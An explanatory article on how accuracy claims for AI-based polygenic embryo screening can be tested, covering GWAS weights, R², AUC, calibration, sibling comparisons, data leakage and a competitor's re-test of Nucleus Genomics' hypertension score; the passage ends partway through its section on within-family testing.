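# Accuracy claims for AI-based polygenic prediction: how to test them and what to require before sale

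## What a polygenic score is and how its accuracy is measured

A polygenic score is a number that estimates, from DNA alone, how a person is likely to compare with other people on a trait such as height, or on the risk of a disease such as type 2 diabetes. It is a sum of many small genetic differences, each multiplied by a weight. "Polygenic" means "of many genes". Height, intelligence and most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic differences, as well as on upbringing, diet and luck, whereas a monogenic condition such as sickle cell anaemia is caused by a mutation in one gene.

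Researchers use polygenic scores mainly to study groups of people. Since around 2020, companies have also sold them to couples having IVF who want help choosing an embryo. The first company in the field, Genomic Prediction, announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025). By May 2026 the sellers were claiming thousands of scored embryos and dozens of births, possibly hundreds, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

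### From DNA variants to a score

Any two human genomes differ along about 0.1% of their length, counting only single-letter changes, according to *The practical guide to superbabies*, a buyer's guide by GeneSmith, who works at the screening company Herasight. A variant is a place in the genome where people commonly differ. Everyone has two copies of each such place, one from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of any given letter there.

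A genome-wide association study (GWAS) estimates a weight for each genetic variant. Researchers collect DNA and measurements from a large number of people, then group them by how many copies of a particular DNA letter they carry at one variant. Suppose people with no copies average 170.00 cm in height, those with one copy 170.05 cm and those with two 170.10 cm. Each copy is associated with an extra 0.5 mm, which is the variant's weight. The researchers do the same for millions of other variants, correcting for age, sex and ancestry. Effects this small are normal; height variants add between 0.1 and 1 mm per copy (Porneso 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). For a disease, the weight is the change in the logarithm of the odds of having it.

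Estimating small effects requires very large studies. Height has a standard deviation of roughly 7 cm, far larger than the half-millimetre effect in the example. For a variant whose two letters are equally common, a study of ten thousand people gives a weight with a standard error of about 1 mm, twice the size of that effect. A study of a million people reduces the standard error to about 0.1 mm.

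A variant's weight measures its association with a trait, and the variant may not cause anything. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so one can get weight because of another's effect. Porneso notes that almost all of the variants in these scores lie in DNA with no known function. A variant that is more common in well-off families can also get weight from the effects of family wealth on children. For that reason, a score's effect may be smaller when siblings are compared, and the share that remains, the δ/β ratio, differs by trait.

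Once the weights exist, the scoring is arithmetic. Here is a toy height score with three variants and two people:

| Variant | Weight per copy | Ana's copies | Ben's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 mm | 2 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 mm | 1 | 1 |
| C | −0.3 mm | 0 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **2.1 mm** | **−0.1 mm** |

Ana's score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1 mm, and Ben's is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1 mm. The best prediction from these three variants is that Ana will be 2.2 mm taller than Ben. A real score usually has thousands or millions of terms. Machine learning can help set the weights, for example by dividing an estimated effect between neighbouring variants, but the result is usually still a weighted sum.

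Analysts then rescale the sum by subtracting the average score of a reference group and dividing by that group's standard deviation, so a score of +1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. A person's score therefore depends on which reference group the analysts chose.

### R², liability R², AUC and calibration

R² is the share of the variation in a trait, within a stated group, that a score accounts for. If heights in a group have a variance of 50 cm² and the errors in predicting height from the score have a variance of 40 cm², the score accounts for 10 of the 50 cm², so R² is 20%.

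Porneso puts the average R² for polygenic scores at about 10%, and adds that this does not mean nine out of ten predictions are wrong. The uncertainty is still wide. IQ tests are designed to have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a score with an R² of 10% narrows the spread around the prediction only to 14.2 points. Porneso attributes a low R² to genes explaining little of the trait. I think that is only part of the reason, because a GWAS with too few people gives noisy weights even for a strongly genetic trait. The clinical geneticist Angus Clarke writes in BioNews that scores often capture a modest fraction of heritability, the share of the variation in a group that comes from genes.

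R² depends on the group and the comparison used, so the same score can have many R² values. For example, if women's heights have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, their variance is about 42 cm², and a score that accounts for 17 cm² of it has an R² of 40% among women. If the group also includes an equal number of men, with the same spread but an average height 13 cm greater, the difference between the sexes doubles the total variance to about 84 cm². The same score still accounts for 17 cm², so its R² falls to 20%.

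A score can also lose accuracy when it is used in a different time or place from the one its weights came from. Porneso gives the extreme example of an education score with weights from sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about schooling today. Clarke makes the same point about people born in 1966 and in 2026. Accuracy also tends to fall in people whose ancestry differs from that of the GWAS participants, most of whom have been European.

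For diseases, plain R² is hard to interpret because the outcome is yes or no and the value depends on how many patients are in the sample. Liability R² avoids this by assuming that underlying risk, called liability, follows a bell curve across the population and that people above a threshold get the disease. It is the share of the variation in liability that the score accounts for. For a disease that affects 10% of people, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If liability R² is 10%, someone whose score is two standard deviations above average has a risk of about 25%, and someone two below has a risk of about 2%. Calculating liability R² requires assuming how common the disease is, and a different assumption gives a different value from the same data.

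The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1. For example, if two patients score 1.2 and 0.3, and three healthy people score 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, there are six ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. The patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

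An AUC also depends on the group in which it is measured. Astral Codex Ten reports a complaint by Herasight that its competitor Orchid had included age in its Alzheimer's predictor. Age separates patients from healthy people very well in a sample of adults of mixed ages, but it cannot separate embryos from one batch because they are all the same age.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a company predicts a 20% risk for each of a thousand people and about 200 fall ill, its predictions are well calibrated at that level. If only 100 fall ill, the predictions are twice as high as they should be. AUC does not detect this error, because halving every predicted risk does not change how people are ranked. A predictor that assigns everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing. Calibration matters a good deal to parents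 weighing a 9% risk of one disease against a 7% risk of another, because they are using the percentages themselves.

### Why siblings' scores differ, and by how much

Siblings have different scores because each parent passes on a random half of their genome. At each variant, a child gets one of the mother's two copies and one of the father's. If a parent's two copies are the same, that parent contributes the same amount to every child's score at that variant.

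The toy score illustrates this effect. Suppose the mother has one copy of A, two of B and none of C, and the father has one copy of A, none of B and one of C. Each of their children has zero, one or two copies of A, exactly one of B, and zero or one of C. The children's scores can range from 0.2 mm to 2.1 mm, while strangers' scores can range from −0.6 mm to 2.6 mm. Clarke argues that the possible scores of a couple's embryos likewise span a narrower range than the population's, because the parents carry two different letters at only some of the relevant variants.

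On average, the variance of a score among siblings is about half its variance among strangers. The halving can be checked on a single variant whose two letters are equally common. In the population, a quarter of people have no copies of the counted letter, half have one and a quarter have two, which gives the count a variance of 0.5. Now look inside families:

- In a quarter of couples, both parents have one copy of each letter. Their children vary as much as the population does, with a variance of 0.5.
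- In half of couples, only one parent does. The variance among the children is 0.25.
- In the remaining quarter, neither does, and the children are all alike.

The average variance within families is ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, half of the population's 0.5. The same result holds for letters of any frequency and for sums of many independent variants. The other half of the variance lies between families. The split is only approximately equal because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which moves some variance from within families to between them. The standard deviation among siblings is about 71% of that among strangers.

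Porneso says that ranking fails with fewer than five embryos because they are too similar. That seems slightly off to me. Embryos from one couple are equally similar however many there are, but a larger batch is more likely to include one with an unusually high or low score.

Siblings also vary less in the trait itself, so R² does not automatically halve among them. According to a reply in the discussion under GeneSmith's guide, the standard deviation of IQ for a randomly chosen embryo of a given couple is 10.6 points (15 divided by √2), and it falls to 9.3 once the prediction from Herasight's score is known. Squaring these gives variances of about 112 and 86, so the score would account for roughly 23% of the variation between siblings. That is more than twice Porneso's average for traits in general, and it is a figure for a company's own product.

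### Embryo screening from biopsy to ranked list

The best-known consumer use of polygenic scores is polygenic embryo screening. Fertility doctors call it preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders, or PGT-P, the name used in the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) ethics opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). IVF embryos can also be tested with two older methods, PGT-A for missing or extra chromosomes and PGT-M for single-gene disorders.

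The process starts with an ordinary IVF cycle. Around the fifth day, when an embryo has about 100 cells, an embryologist removes a few (five or six, according to Orchid's *Patient Information*) from the outer layer that later forms the placenta. Laboratory technicians extract the DNA, but there is too little to read directly, because high-quality sequencing reads each stretch 30 times or more and destroys the DNA in the process. The technicians therefore copy the DNA first. The copying is uneven. GeneSmith describes some regions being copied a hundred times over and others not at all, and some copying errors look like real mutations.

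The companies read the copied DNA in different ways. Genomic Prediction has used arrays, an older technology that checks about 1.7 million positions, or 0.03% of the genome, and it infers many of the remaining variants from those. Orchid sequences the whole genome. Herasight can do that too, but for embryos that have had only a cheap chromosome test, it can instead sequence the parents in great detail and work out which stretches of their chromosomes each embryo inherited. Nucleus Genomics started by computing its own predictions from the raw data of Genomic Prediction's test. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find…* that customers can now send Nucleus DNA data for up to 20 embryos, and that Nucleus describes its software as AI that reads more than 7 million positions in each.

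Software then computes the scores and turns the disease scores into risks. The parents get a report with a line for each embryo. GeneSmith's sample report includes an embryo that almost all parents would pass over, with a slightly raised IQ prediction and a 9% lifetime risk of schizophrenia. Some companies also combine the diseases into one index. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026) describes the method from a customer's side, with each disease weighted in proportion to the years of healthy life lost to it. Genomic Prediction sells such an index as its Embryo Health Score, which covers heart disease, diabetes, some cancers and mental illness (Femtech Insider, 2025). One couple in GeneSmith's guide put their own weights for every trait and disease into a spreadsheet. In GeneSmith's experience, most parents rule out embryos with a very high risk of something serious,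 then choose the best of the rest on one or two things they care about, usually IQ or a disease in the family.

### The companies and their prices

Four companies dominate the market. Genomic Prediction and Orchid score diseases only. Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Nucleus has the longest menu, which also includes eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Long menus need careful reading because they can include tests other than polygenic scores. At its launch, Nucleus Genomics advertised more than 900 hereditary conditions and 40 further analyses, and by December 2026 the number of hereditary conditions had grown to about 2,000, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Most of these conditions are single-gene disorders, and tests for them rest on different, firmer evidence than polygenic scores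 do.

Prices are hard to confirm. Orchid's patient page links to a loan company but lists no price, and the figure usually quoted for its test comes from Freethink's *Startup can now screen IVF embryos for 1000+ diseases*, which is at least a year old. For Herasight, the title of a 2026 podcast episode, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, gives half the price that other sources report for the full service.

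| Company | Polygenic menu | Price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Diseases | $3,250 for five embryos (mid-2025) | Astral Codex Ten |
| Orchid | Diseases | $2,500 per embryo (2025 or earlier) | Freethink |
| Nucleus | Diseases, IQ, height, appearance and other traits | About $6,000 for up to 20 embryos (November 2026) | Komando |
| Herasight, health only | Diseases | $20,000 for ten embryos, then $1,500 each | GeneSmith |
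| Herasight, standard | Diseases, IQ, height and other traits | $50,000 for any number of embryos | GeneSmith |

In 2025 Astral Codex Ten listed higher prices for two of these companies, $9,249 for Nucleus and $53,250 for Herasight. Both exceed the prices in the table by about $3,250, which is what Genomic Prediction charged for five embryos. The higher prices therefore probably include the cost of reading the embryos' DNA, and a customer who brings data from another laboratory will probably have to pay for that separately.

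The score is a small part of the bill for many couples. Clinics may also charge for the biopsy, which is listed at $2,496 in the University of Michigan's *Genetic Testing of Embryos* (2024). GeneSmith estimates that one round of IVF costs $14,000 to $40,000 and that most people spend $55,000 to $150,000 in total. Reading DNA is getting cheaper. In April 2026, GenEmbryomics (2026) and Genomic Prediction launched embryo sequencing at under $500 per embryo, although its polygenic modules were still in development.

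The two most detailed accounts of this market come from people with ties to it. GeneSmith joined Herasight while writing the guide and owns some stock in Genomic Prediction. The Astral Codex Ten post is by someone who has used Orchid and Herasight on his own embryos, and who began writing it after Herasight asked him to cover its white paper. Their descriptions of the laboratory steps are useful, but their rankings of the companies deserve more caution.

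### Scores for adults in clinics

Doctors are interested in polygenic scores for adults mainly for prevention. Porneso writes that researchers are evaluating scores for cardiovascular disease, hoping to find high scorers early and treat them before they fall ill. They are also calling for prospective studies that follow high scorers through life to see whether early treatment lowers their risk. Clarke doubts even this use, arguing that lifestyle advice is usually the same for everyone. He sees no evidence that a score makes people follow it.

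Clinics and IVF laboratories use polygenic scores for different decisions. A doctor compares a patient with unrelated people to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify a drug or an extra scan. The doctor also knows the patient's blood pressure, cholesterol level and medical history, and can change course next year. A couple choosing an embryo compare siblings without any such measurements, and they choose once, decades before most of the diseases would appear. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has published guidance on polygenic scores for clinicians and rejects their use on embryos for now in the same document, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG: Do Not Use Polygenic Risk Scores for Embryo Selection*. ASRM would limit PGT-P to supervised research.

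A score can therefore be good enough for one purpose and nearly useless for another, and an accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which. In autumn 2026, for example, Nucleus claimed a 14-point IQ gap, but that was between the best and worst embryos in a batch. Komando cites an outside analysis that puts the advantage over an average embryo nearer 5 points, and the advertising industry's watchdog had already told the company in September to change ads about picking the embryo with the highest IQ. For any such figure, a buyer or regulator has to ask who it is accurate for, who is being compared with whom, and what decision it will inform.

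## Finding out what the model is and whether its test data were separate

An accuracy figure describes one model, measured on one group of people. Before asking whether the figure also applies among siblings or in other populations, a buyer or regulator has to find out what the model does and whether the developers built it using data from anyone in the test group. Companies often describe the model only as "AI". According to Komando, Nucleus's founder pitched the company's newest IQ predictor with the line "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too."

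The word can refer to quite different methods, most of which still produce a weighted sum.

### Where machine learning comes in

Before Nucleus sold embryo tests, the geneticist Sasha Gusev examined its IQ test for adults in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a post on his blog The Infinitesimal. He found "very little AI involved". Researchers get the GWAS weights by running a great many ordinary regressions, then adjust them with further regressions. He suspected that Nucleus was downloading public weights and adding them up.

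The adjusting matters because a GWAS weight is a noisy estimate. SBayesRC, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024 and Herasight uses, adjusts weights in a Bayesian way. It starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how large a variant's effect is likely to be, and combines that with the GWAS estimate. Suppose a study finds that a variant adds 0.5 mm to height, with a standard error of 0.3 mm. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation p, the best estimate is the GWAS weight multiplied by p² / (p² + 0.3²):

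- If p is 0.6 mm, the weight becomes 0.40 mm.
- If p is 0.3 mm, it becomes 0.25 mm.
- If p is 0.1 mm, it becomes 0.05 mm.

The same measurement therefore gives a weight eight times larger under the widest prior than under the narrowest. SBayesRC sets each variant's prior from functional annotations, which record what a stretch of DNA does, such as whether it codes for part of a protein. The real method mixes several bell curves and accounts for neighbouring variants that people inherit together, but the principle is the same.

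Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* (2025) describes how the company used annotations like these to build scores for 17 diseases. The data came from several large collections, including FinnGen in Finland, the Million Veteran Program in the United States and UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 British volunteers. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight had data on about 250,000 patients and 1.5 million people without the disease. The score for each disease is a fixed list of about 7.3 million weights.

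A neural network can also set the priors. Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson (2025) built one such system, DeepWAS, in *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations using Accelerated Linear Algebra*. The network takes in features of the DNA around a variant, such as whether proteins can reach it and whether other primates share it, and outputs the prior variance (p² in the example above). Training adjusts the network to make the published GWAS results as probable as possible, which requires heavy calculation on a huge table of correlations between variants. DeepWAS makes this feasible by cutting the genome into 2,700 windows of a million positions each.

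Larger networks fitted the data better than small ones only when Amin and colleagues used this full calculation instead of the usual shortcut, which ignores most of the information in the correlations. DeepWAS still uses a linear model of the trait, so a person's score would again be a weighted sum. The gains were in predicting held-out genetic data. Amin and colleagues suggest that disease prediction might also improve, but they did not show that a DeepWAS score predicts illness better than an SBayesRC score.

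The most ambitious approach replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts the trait directly from a person's variants. Such a network can represent epistasis, where the effect of one variant depends on another. If variant A raises disease risk only in people who also carry variant B, a weighted sum can only give A its average effect across everyone, whereas a network can in principle learn the combination.

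### How much neural networks add

So far, networks that predict traits directly have mostly been less accurate than weighted sums. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 28 traits, 21 of them cancers, in 125,000 UK Biobank volunteers of European ancestry. For each trait, they took an existing linear score from the PGS Catalog, a public library of scores. They trained networks on about 1.2 million variants from 75,000 of the volunteers, used another 25,000 to choose between a large and a small network, and kept the remaining 25,000 for testing.

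Kelemen and colleagues multiplied each variant by its weight in the linear score before feeding it into the networks, so a network that only added up its inputs would have matched the linear score. The median network reached only 93.2% of the linear score's R². When the researchers also gave the networks as many as 198 facts about people's lives and health, to detect genes whose effects depend on circumstances, the networks reached 94.9% of the R² of a linear model with similar information.

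They also trained every network twice, with and without the nonlinear step between its layers. A network without that step reduces mathematically to a weighted sum. The nonlinear versions did better by a median of 6.9%, but simulations showed that some of this advantage can arise without epistasis. Suppose an unmeasured variant C affects height, and its measured neighbours A and B each track it imperfectly. People with both A and B nearly always have C, while people with only one of them often do not. A nonlinear network will fit an interaction between A and B, even though C's effect is additive. In simulated traits with no epistasis, nonlinear networks still beat linear ones by 3.7%. Even when the researchers built a trait entirely from four-way interactions, the advantage was only about 10%, because much of an interaction shows up as an average effect of each variant, which a linear network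 can also capture.

Data access probably explains part of the linear scores' lead. To protect privacy, researchers usually publish only the association between each variant and the trait. Those associations are enough to build a linear score from many studies. A network that predicts traits directly needs each person's DNA and health record, so it is usually trained on fewer people.

Some networks do beat linear models. In Sigurdsson and colleagues' *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* (2023), a network trained on UK Biobank data beat a linear model for type 1 diabetes by 0.04 in AUC. A real gain is plausible here because much of the genetic risk of type 1 diabetes lies in one immune region with known interactions. However, the linear model was trained on the same volunteers, so the test did not compare the network with a score built from many pooled studies. *Modeling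 gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* describes PRS-Net, a network that links genes in a graph and also improved on linear scores.

*Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes* (Muneeb, Ascher and colleagues, 2026) covered more traits with far fewer people, using DNA files that 1,188 people had posted publicly. Polygenic scores had the highest AUC for 53 traits, and machine learning or deep learning did for 27. In 41% of comparisons, the gap between the best methods of each type was five AUC points or less. Averaged over all traits, the best polygenic score had an AUC of 0.713, against 0.681 for the best machine learning or deep learning model. The ranking is uncertain because the sample was so small, and the way the team chose its winners adds to the doubt, as explained below.

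Future networks may still do better. UK Biobank lists a project by an American company, Advocate AI Corp., that began in February 2026 and is meant to measure how much new deep neural networks add to polygenic scores, including for ranking siblings. For now, a claim that "AI" makes a score more accurate should be backed by a comparison with a good linear score on the same test people.

### Origin and Vitruvian

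Nucleus has released two families of models that it calls AI. In October 2025 it launched Origin, which Nucleus Genomics' *Genomics Goes Public* calls a set of nine "open-weight AI models". The press release states that Origin learned from "millions of people", beats every earlier accuracy benchmark and can more than halve the risk of common diseases with five embryos.

The accompanying preprint, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, is more modest. It reports about 1.5 million people and describes the accuracy as "matching or exceeding" published benchmarks. Nucleus used a familiar method, pooling the results of several GWASs for each disease and building a polygenic score from them. The nine diseases are Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer, prostate cancer, coronary artery disease, hypertension, endometriosis, rheumatoid arthritis, and type 1 and type 2 diabetes.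 The highest liability R² is 22.9%, for type 2 diabetes. Herasight's preprint, *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, gives 21% for the same disease. Two companies that pool large GWASs would be expected to get similar results, and a neural network isn't needed to explain either figure.

"Open-weight" is the more useful part of the label. Each weight in a polygenic score belongs to one variant, unlike the billions of weights in a language model, which nobody can easily interpret. An outsider with a table of Origin's weights can therefore recompute any person's score, and one with access to a biobank can measure the accuracy independently. The table does not show who was in the training data or whether customers' reports use the same weights.

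Vitruvian followed in September 2026 and covers IQ and height as well as health. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) summarises the technical document Nucleus published about it. The IQ model uses about 7 million variants. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, and it accounted for about 19% of the cognitive variation. The 14.3-point IQ gap in the company's advertising is calculated from such figures, and no one has yet measured the IQs of children chosen this way.

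Herasight's weighted sums from 2025 include close to seven million variants, so a model with that many is not necessarily modern AI. A buyer cannot tell from the count whether Vitruvian's "machine learning" sets the weights in such a sum, as SBayesRC does, or replaces the sum.

It also matters what Nucleus counted as cognitive variation in its 19% figure. Gusev estimated that the best available predictor of IQ accounted for about 6% of the variation, and that even a perfect score built from common variants would account for only about 19%. Scores have improved since he wrote, but researchers can also raise R² by correcting for the unreliability of short tests. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, a score that accounts for 11.4% of the variation in test results accounts for 19% of the variation in the ability behind them (11.4 / 0.6), and a company could honestly report either figure.

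Nucleus described Origin as the first of a planned series of open-weight models. A buyer can reasonably ask for Vitruvian's weights too, along with a list of the studies used to derive them.

### Why a stronger learner can pick up more confounding

A model trained on unrelated people learns to use any signal that helps predict the trait, including family background. A better algorithm therefore can't be expected to separate the effects of family background from the real effects of genes.

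Suppose half of all families are well off, and their children grow 10 mm taller on average because of better food. A variant with no effect on height is present in 60% of people from well-off families and 40% of everyone else. This means 60% of carriers come from well-off families, compared with 40% of non-carriers. Carriers are therefore 0.2 × 10 mm = 2 mm taller on average, and a GWAS gives the variant a weight of 2 mm. If one sibling carries the variant and the other does not, the variant makes no difference to their heights.

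A larger study would measure the 2 mm more precisely but would not fix this problem. A more powerful model could make it worse by combining hundreds of such variants to identify well-off families quite reliably. It would then predict nearly the whole centimetre, and its R² among strangers would rise without any improvement in its ability to rank siblings.

Priors from functional annotations do not solve the problem either. They change how much a method shrinks each weight, but family background still contributes to the associations in the data. A variant in a gene that is active in the brain can be more common in educated families for reasons unrelated to the gene.

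In an example Gusev gives from real data, a polygenic score for years of education accounted for 12% of the variation, but only 5% once researchers took the parents' education into account. He notes that this kind of confounding seems negligible for most traits and is concentrated in education, IQ and related traits. An "AI" label on an IQ predictor therefore deserves more suspicion than the same label on a diabetes predictor.

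*Within-family validation of polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* explains that researchers usually correct for ancestry with principal components and linear mixed models. Principal components are numbers that summarise a person's ancestry. Including them in the GWAS regressions reduces the effect attributed to a variant merely because it is common in a taller or richer population. The correction is good but imperfect, and a network that takes in raw genotypes may find patterns the correction misses. Muneeb and colleagues warn that in a mixed collection like theirs, a model can learn people's ancestry or the brand of their DNA test instead of biology. Only a within-family test can show how much of a score's accuracy comes from this.

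### Whether the test people were separate

Even if a company discloses that its product is a weighted sum of 7 million variants, its accuracy figure can still be wrong because of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Data leakage has inflated results in many fields that use machine learning, and some forms of it are specific to genetics.

**The same people in both groups.** Every GWAS weight contains some noise from the particular people in the study. If those people are also in the test group, the score predicts them well partly because its weights were fitted to that noise. Suppose someone uses 100,000 people to fit weights for 10,000 variants together, and none of the variants affects the trait. The score will account for about 10% of the variation among those 100,000 people, because the average R² from useless predictors is roughly the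 number of predictors divided by the number of people. Among new people the same score accounts for nothing. With 1.5 million people the false R² drops to about 0.7%, which is still large compared with the R² of only about 1% that Herasight gives for the best current scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

The problem comes up often because UK Biobank supplies part of the data for many GWASs and also has tens of thousands of siblings for testing. A company can use it for both training and testing if it reruns the GWAS without the test people. Kelemen and colleagues avoided the overlap by accepting only scores whose training data excluded UK Biobank. Nucleus tested Origin on 40,872 siblings, and a reader of the preprint should look for a statement that none of them were among the 1.5 million.

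**Relatives in both training and test data.** Removing the test people from the training data is not enough if their siblings remain. Siblings share about half of the DNA that varies between people, and they grew up in the same home, so a model that overfits one has learned something about the other. The kinship coefficient measures relatedness and is 0.25 for full siblings, 0.125 for half-siblings and 0.0625 for first cousins. Kelemen and colleagues kept only people whose coefficients with one another were below 0.0884, which excludes half-siblings, uncles and aunts but not first cousins. A company that tests on siblings should ideally remove the siblings' other close relatives from the GWAS too.

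**Choosing the best score on the test set.** Even a useless score will sometimes do well by luck. On a test set of 100 patients and 100 healthy people, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.04. If a company tries 20 useless and unrelated scores and reports the best one, the reported AUC will average about 0.58 instead of 0.50.

Muneeb and colleagues tried 675 settings for each of their polygenic score tools, along with more than 100 learned models, and reported the setting with the highest average AUC on the test data. They call the benchmark exploratory for that reason, and the results show signs of the inflated accuracy expected from this kind of selection. The highest AUCs came from the traits with the fewest people, and two traits had a perfect AUC of 1, which the team attributes to very small, unbalanced samples.

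Two members of the same team, Muneeb and Ascher (2026), took more care in *EFGPP*, a study of migraine. They divided 733 UK Biobank volunteers into training, validation and test groups, and rotated the groups five times. They built models on the training group and chose between them on the validation group. One polygenic score for migraine had an average AUC of 0.999 on the training group, 0.785 on the validation group and 0.521 on the test group, barely better than chance. The 0.785 could mislead, because it comes from people outside the training group and a company could present it as a test result. Even 0.521 may be slightly too high, because Muneeb and Ascher picked this score for their comparison on the basis that it had the best test AUC of its type.

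**A company can test one model properly and sell customers another.** Orchid's white paper is a mild case. Its type 2 diabetes and Alzheimer's figures came from models that included age. Herasight calculated that the headline diabetes result implied a liability R² of about 17%, while a second measure in a footnote, which left age out, implied about 5%. The 5% model is the one parents use to choose among embryos. Orchid says in the white paper that it used the same covariates as the studies it was comparing itself with, and after Herasight's criticism it added an AUC without age for its Alzheimer's score.

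Published weights make it easier to catch a company using a different model from the one it published. A customer with raw DNA data for three people can compute their scores from the weights and compare the gaps between them with the gaps in the company's reports. Scaling scores to a reference group shifts and stretches them all in the same way, so the ratio between the gaps should stay the same. If the gap between the first two people is twice the gap between the last two in the computed scores, it should also be twice as large in the reports. If the ratios clearly differ, the company is using another model or has adjusted the scores for something, such as ancestry, and should be able to say which.

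### The hypertension re-test

In July 2025 Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, tried to work out how accurate Nucleus's scores were and published the results in the announcement of its own product. Nucleus had not published any validation at the time, so Herasight used reports that five Nucleus customers agreed to share. The reports were for adults, but nothing on Nucleus's website suggested that its embryo test used different scores.

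Nine of the disease scores appeared to be freely available ones from the PGS Catalog, and nearly all came from studies at least five years old. The ADHD score had 12 variants, and one for Parkinson's disease had 50.

A customer report gives a person's score, their risk of the disease and the average risk. Under the liability model, those three numbers determine R², so anyone can calculate the accuracy a report implies. Herasight did this, then measured the accuracy of the same public scores directly in UK Biobank. For hypertension, the reports implied a liability R² of 11.7%, but the measured value was 0.6%.

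The effect on a customer is easy to calculate. Nucleus's reports gave the average lifetime risk of hypertension as 48.5%. If liability follows a bell curve, 48.5% of people are above a threshold 0.038 standard deviations over the average. A person at the 95th percentile of the score is 1.645 standard deviations above the average score (z = 1.645). People with that score have an average liability of z × √R², with a standard deviation of √(1 − R²). Their risk is the share of this narrower bell curve that lies above the threshold.

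| Step | Implied by the reports | Found on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability R² | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| √R² | 0.342 | 0.077 |
| Average liability at z = 1.645 | 0.563 | 0.127 |
| Spread, √(1 − R²) | 0.940 | 0.997 |
| Distance above the threshold, in spreads | (0.563 − 0.038) / 0.940 = 0.56 | (0.127 − 0.038) / 0.997 = 0.09 |
| **Risk of hypertension** | **71%** | **54%** |

A customer with a high score would see a risk 22 points above average, when the score supports a rise of only 5 or 6. Someone at the 5th percentile would see 26%, when the re-test supports 43%. An AUC would not reveal this error because it doesn't measure calibration.

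The ADHD result was worse. The reports implied that the score accounted for at least 4% of the variation in risk, about four times as much as the best scores, which use millions of variants. When Herasight rebuilt and tested the 12-variant score, it did no better than chance.

Herasight competes with Nucleus, so its findings need checking. The 0.6% figure comes from a public score and a biobank that other researchers can use, so a neutral team could repeat the test. For breast cancer and schizophrenia, Herasight's re-tests agreed closely with results that other groups had published. If data from any UK Biobank volunteers had been used to build the public scores, the overlap would have made the scores look better, not worse. The least certain part is Herasight's inference about which public scores Nucleus was using, which Nucleus had not confirmed.

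The R² of 11.7% for hypertension is less certain because it depends on how Nucleus converted scores into risks. The five reports implied values from 0% to 5% for schizophrenia, which is odd if the company used one formula and one score for everybody. Nucleus may have been adjusting the risks for something else. On August 1, 2025, Herasight withdrew a passage about the conversion because ambiguous wording kept Herasight from making a definite statement. An R² of 11.7% is possible for hypertension, as Herasight's own score exceeds 15%. The dispute is only about whether Nucleus's score could reach 11.7%.

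Nucleus does not seem to have answered the hypertension figures directly. *Genetics testing startup Nucleus Genomics criticized for its embryo product* reports that, when the embryo test drew criticism, a spokesperson defended using polygenic scores for individuals by citing a 2018 paper with validated methods for five common diseases. That paper supports the general idea, but a good result for one score does not show that a different score works. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) reports that Nucleus also replied in November 2025 to a blogger's separate accusations, which remain in dispute.

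Origin, which Nucleus released three months after the critique, is the closest thing to a reply. It has published weights and a new hypertension score. The 0.6% figure applies to the older score, so it isn't evidence against Origin. Anyone with access to a suitable biobank can now run the same kind of re-test on the new score.

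## Testing the score between siblings

A company can keep the people it tests on separate from its training data and still report a higher accuracy than its customers will get. The people in an ordinary test set come from different families, so a score can predict their traits partly by picking up differences in family background. A couple's embryos all have the same parents, so a score helps in choosing among them only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings.

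Researchers measure the gap with two numbers. The population effect, β, is how much a trait differs per standard deviation of the score among unrelated people. The direct effect, δ, is the difference per standard deviation that comes through a person's own genes. Analysts usually measure the trait in standard deviations too, so a β of 0.4 means that people one standard deviation higher on the score average 0.4 standard deviations higher on the trait. The δ/β ratio is the share of the population effect that remains when the score is tested within families.

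### Why β can be larger than δ

Among unrelated people, a high score tends to go along with other things that affect the trait, and β counts all of them.

People whose ancestors lived in different regions differ slightly in their DNA, and also in their diets, schools and incomes. Geneticists call this population stratification. Among white British volunteers in UK Biobank, the main axis of genetic variation roughly separates people born in England from people born in Scotland (Sotoudeh, Trejo and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying direct genetic signal captured by principal component adjustment*). A GWAS can give weight to a variant merely because it is more common in one region, just as it can with a variant that is more common in well-off families, and neither weight is useful for comparing siblings.

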